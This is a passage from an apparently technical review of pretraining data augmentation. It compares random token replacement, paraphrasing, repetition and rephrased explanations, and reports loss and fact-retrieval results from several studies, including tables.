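where α is the probability that the token is genuine, P is the true distribution of what follows it, and π gives the frequencies of tokens in the whole corpus. Suppose "York" follows "New" 60% of the time but makes up only 0.1% of the corpus. With α = 0.85, the best prediction for "York" is 51%, which is too low for clean text. Just as input noise shrinks the weights of a linear model, replacement shrinks predictions towards the corpus average.

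The loss increases most when text is predictable. A token that is certain to come next gets a probability of only about 85%, which adds 0.16 to the loss. If each token were independent of the one before, P would equal π and the loss would not increase.

Shin and Kim trained language models on 2 million generated tokens, repeated about 65 times, at several levels of predictability, and applied the decomposition at three of them. On the two less predictable sources, replacement cut the memorisation term by 58% to 62% and left the lowest loss unchanged. On the most predictable source, it did not reduce memorisation and raised the lowest loss by 0.12. With abundant text, replacement only raised the loss, by 0.02 to 0.05. Replacement therefore does some harm from the start, and its benefit comes only after overfitting begins.

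Replacement reduced the damage that memorising does to predictions on new text, but it did not stop the models from memorising. Models trained with it reproduced more 50-token stretches of the training text word for word than models trained without it.

They then trained a model with 336 million parameters on ten real corpora, replacing 15% of tokens. The larger corpora had 7.4 million tokens, which the model processed about 22 times. The table shows how much replacement lowered the loss at the end of training and at the best point of each run.

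| Corpus | Reduction at the end | Reduction at the best point |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese web text | 1.14 | 0.09 |
| Korean web text | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Korean speech transcripts | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Chess games | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Source code | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| System logs | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Database table definitions | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Database table definitions with queries | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Road accident records | 0.04 | 0.00 |
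| Census records | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Replacement lowered the final loss on nine of the ten corpora, although the differences for the system logs and the two database corpora could be due to chance. It raised the loss on the census records, which are so repetitive that a standard compression program shrinks them to about 5% of their size. None of 64 other collections of prose and code shrank below 9%. This result agrees with the theory, but one corpus is not enough to show how predictable text must be before replacement does harm.

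The large reductions at the end come from runs that continued far beyond their best point, where a careful developer would have stopped. Shin and Kim ran a fairer test on web text, choosing the best of five training lengths, from two to eight epochs, for each method. In this comparison, replacement lowered the loss by 0.16 on Korean text and 0.08 on Japanese. In the two-epoch runs it raised the loss by 0.06 on both, as expected if a second pass over a text is nearly as useful as new text.

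### Why invariance does not explain random replacement

In "the capital of France is Paris", random replacement might turn "France" into "Peru". The model is still trained to predict "Paris", although the right answer is now "Lima". The usual justification for augmentation, that it leaves the correct label unchanged, fails here. A model fully invariant to replacement would ignore its context and always predict the corpus frequencies π.

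Training with 15% replacement moves the model slightly towards that useless state, which explains why 30% did worse than 15% and why predictable text suffers most. Tolerance of wrong words does not help on the tests either, since the test text contains no replaced tokens. Reversal also fits the invariance account poorly, because the marker at the start lets the model make quite different predictions in the two directions.

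### Facts that need several wordings

A paraphrase does preserve meaning, so learned invariance is a more plausible explanation for the benefits of paraphrasing. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and used templates to write a six-sentence biography of each, with facts such as birth date, university and employer. They trained a model on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and finally asked it about the other half.

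A model trained hundreds of times on one biography per person could continue the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. The same network, trained with the same settings on five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, answered 96.6%. Accuracy was 41% with five wordings in a fixed sentence order, and 70% with the same six sentences in five different orders.

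To find the reason, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state. When the model had trained on a single biography of each person, the classifier could hardly identify the employer until just before the employer's name appeared in the text. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, as if a person's birth date and university implied a certain job. After training on varied biographies, the classifiers could recover all six facts from the person's name alone. Varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people with only one biography, so not every fact has to appear in several wordings.

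Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, first trained one model on invented capitals written as plain statements, and another on the same capitals written in five forms, including a question and a command. They then trained both models identically on new capitals, all written as statements. Both models completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new capitals. When prompted with the list entry "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first model got none right and the second got 97.7% right.

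The difference must come from the first stage, because both models were trained on the same number of new facts in the same wording. Even when the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital, the model averaged 68% on two unfamiliar forms, against 1% after statements alone. The model trained on five forms also had more similar internal states just before the answer when different forms were used to request the same fact, which is direct evidence of a learned invariance. Ordinary rewording of the statements did not have this effect. When a small amount of variety was added, accuracy on the list form was 0.3% with rewording and 38% with questions, commands and similar forms.

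*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on repeated statements of a fact with training on a mixture of restatements, questions and implications of it. Models trained on repetition scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because their answers were often only roughly right. For models trained on the mixture, the difference was only 3 or 4 points.

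### Paraphrases and repeats at equal length

These experiments suggest that paraphrases should beat repeats whenever the total amount of text is the same, but the results are mixed. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) took models already trained on a large part of the web and trained them further on 36 new documents, such as scientific papers and court opinions. Every condition used the same number of tokens about the documents. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, some about facts stated in the documents and others about conclusions that follow from them. "Explanations" are blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers about the same material.

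| Text added | Stated facts | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing was hardly better than repetition here, and Lee and colleagues found that its advantage shrinks as batches get larger. Explanations helped much more, even though they contained the exact answers less often than the originals. These results may differ from those for the invented biographies because a model trained on web text has training data that already states facts in many ways. If Jang and colleagues are right that retrieval carries over between facts, such a model has less to learn from new wordings.

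Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared repetition with paraphrasing in models trained from scratch. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was better for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, and repetition was better for models with more than about 190 million. According to their fitted formula, repetition is worth at most about four additional corpora for a model of 600 million parameters, and paraphrasing is worth less than one. A small model wrote the paraphrases as tables and lists of questions, while the test used ordinary documents, so the change of style may have hurt large models more. Chai and Xiong object that formulas of this kind cannot describe runs in which repetition makes a model worse than a single epoch would. This happened in about a quarter of their own repeated runs that had a single-epoch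 run for comparison.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, obtained clearer gains using a model with 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens of web text. They tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay for each method. Repeating the documents gave a loss of 3.55 on new web text. Adding 32 rephrased versions of each document reduced the loss to 3.41, which they estimate is equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text. Xu and colleagues estimate a somewhat smaller gain of 1.3 times for random blanks, also on top of strong weight decay, but the two estimates come from different formulas and amounts of text.

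In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and averaged their accuracy over 14 tests. Training twice on the same 10 billion tokens of web text gave 45.5%, and training once on 20 billion different tokens gave 46.2%. Replacing the second pass with a rephrased version of the text gave 49.2%, so rephrased text helped more than new text. The number of independent documents can't explain that result. Rephrasing can bring text closer to the style of the tests, and the model that does it may add knowledge from its own, much larger training set.

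Outside knowledge may also have affected the comparisons by Lee, Qin and Kim and their colleagues, because they all used separately trained models to write the new versions. The template biographies are cleaner evidence for the effect of wording, because the templates added no facts.
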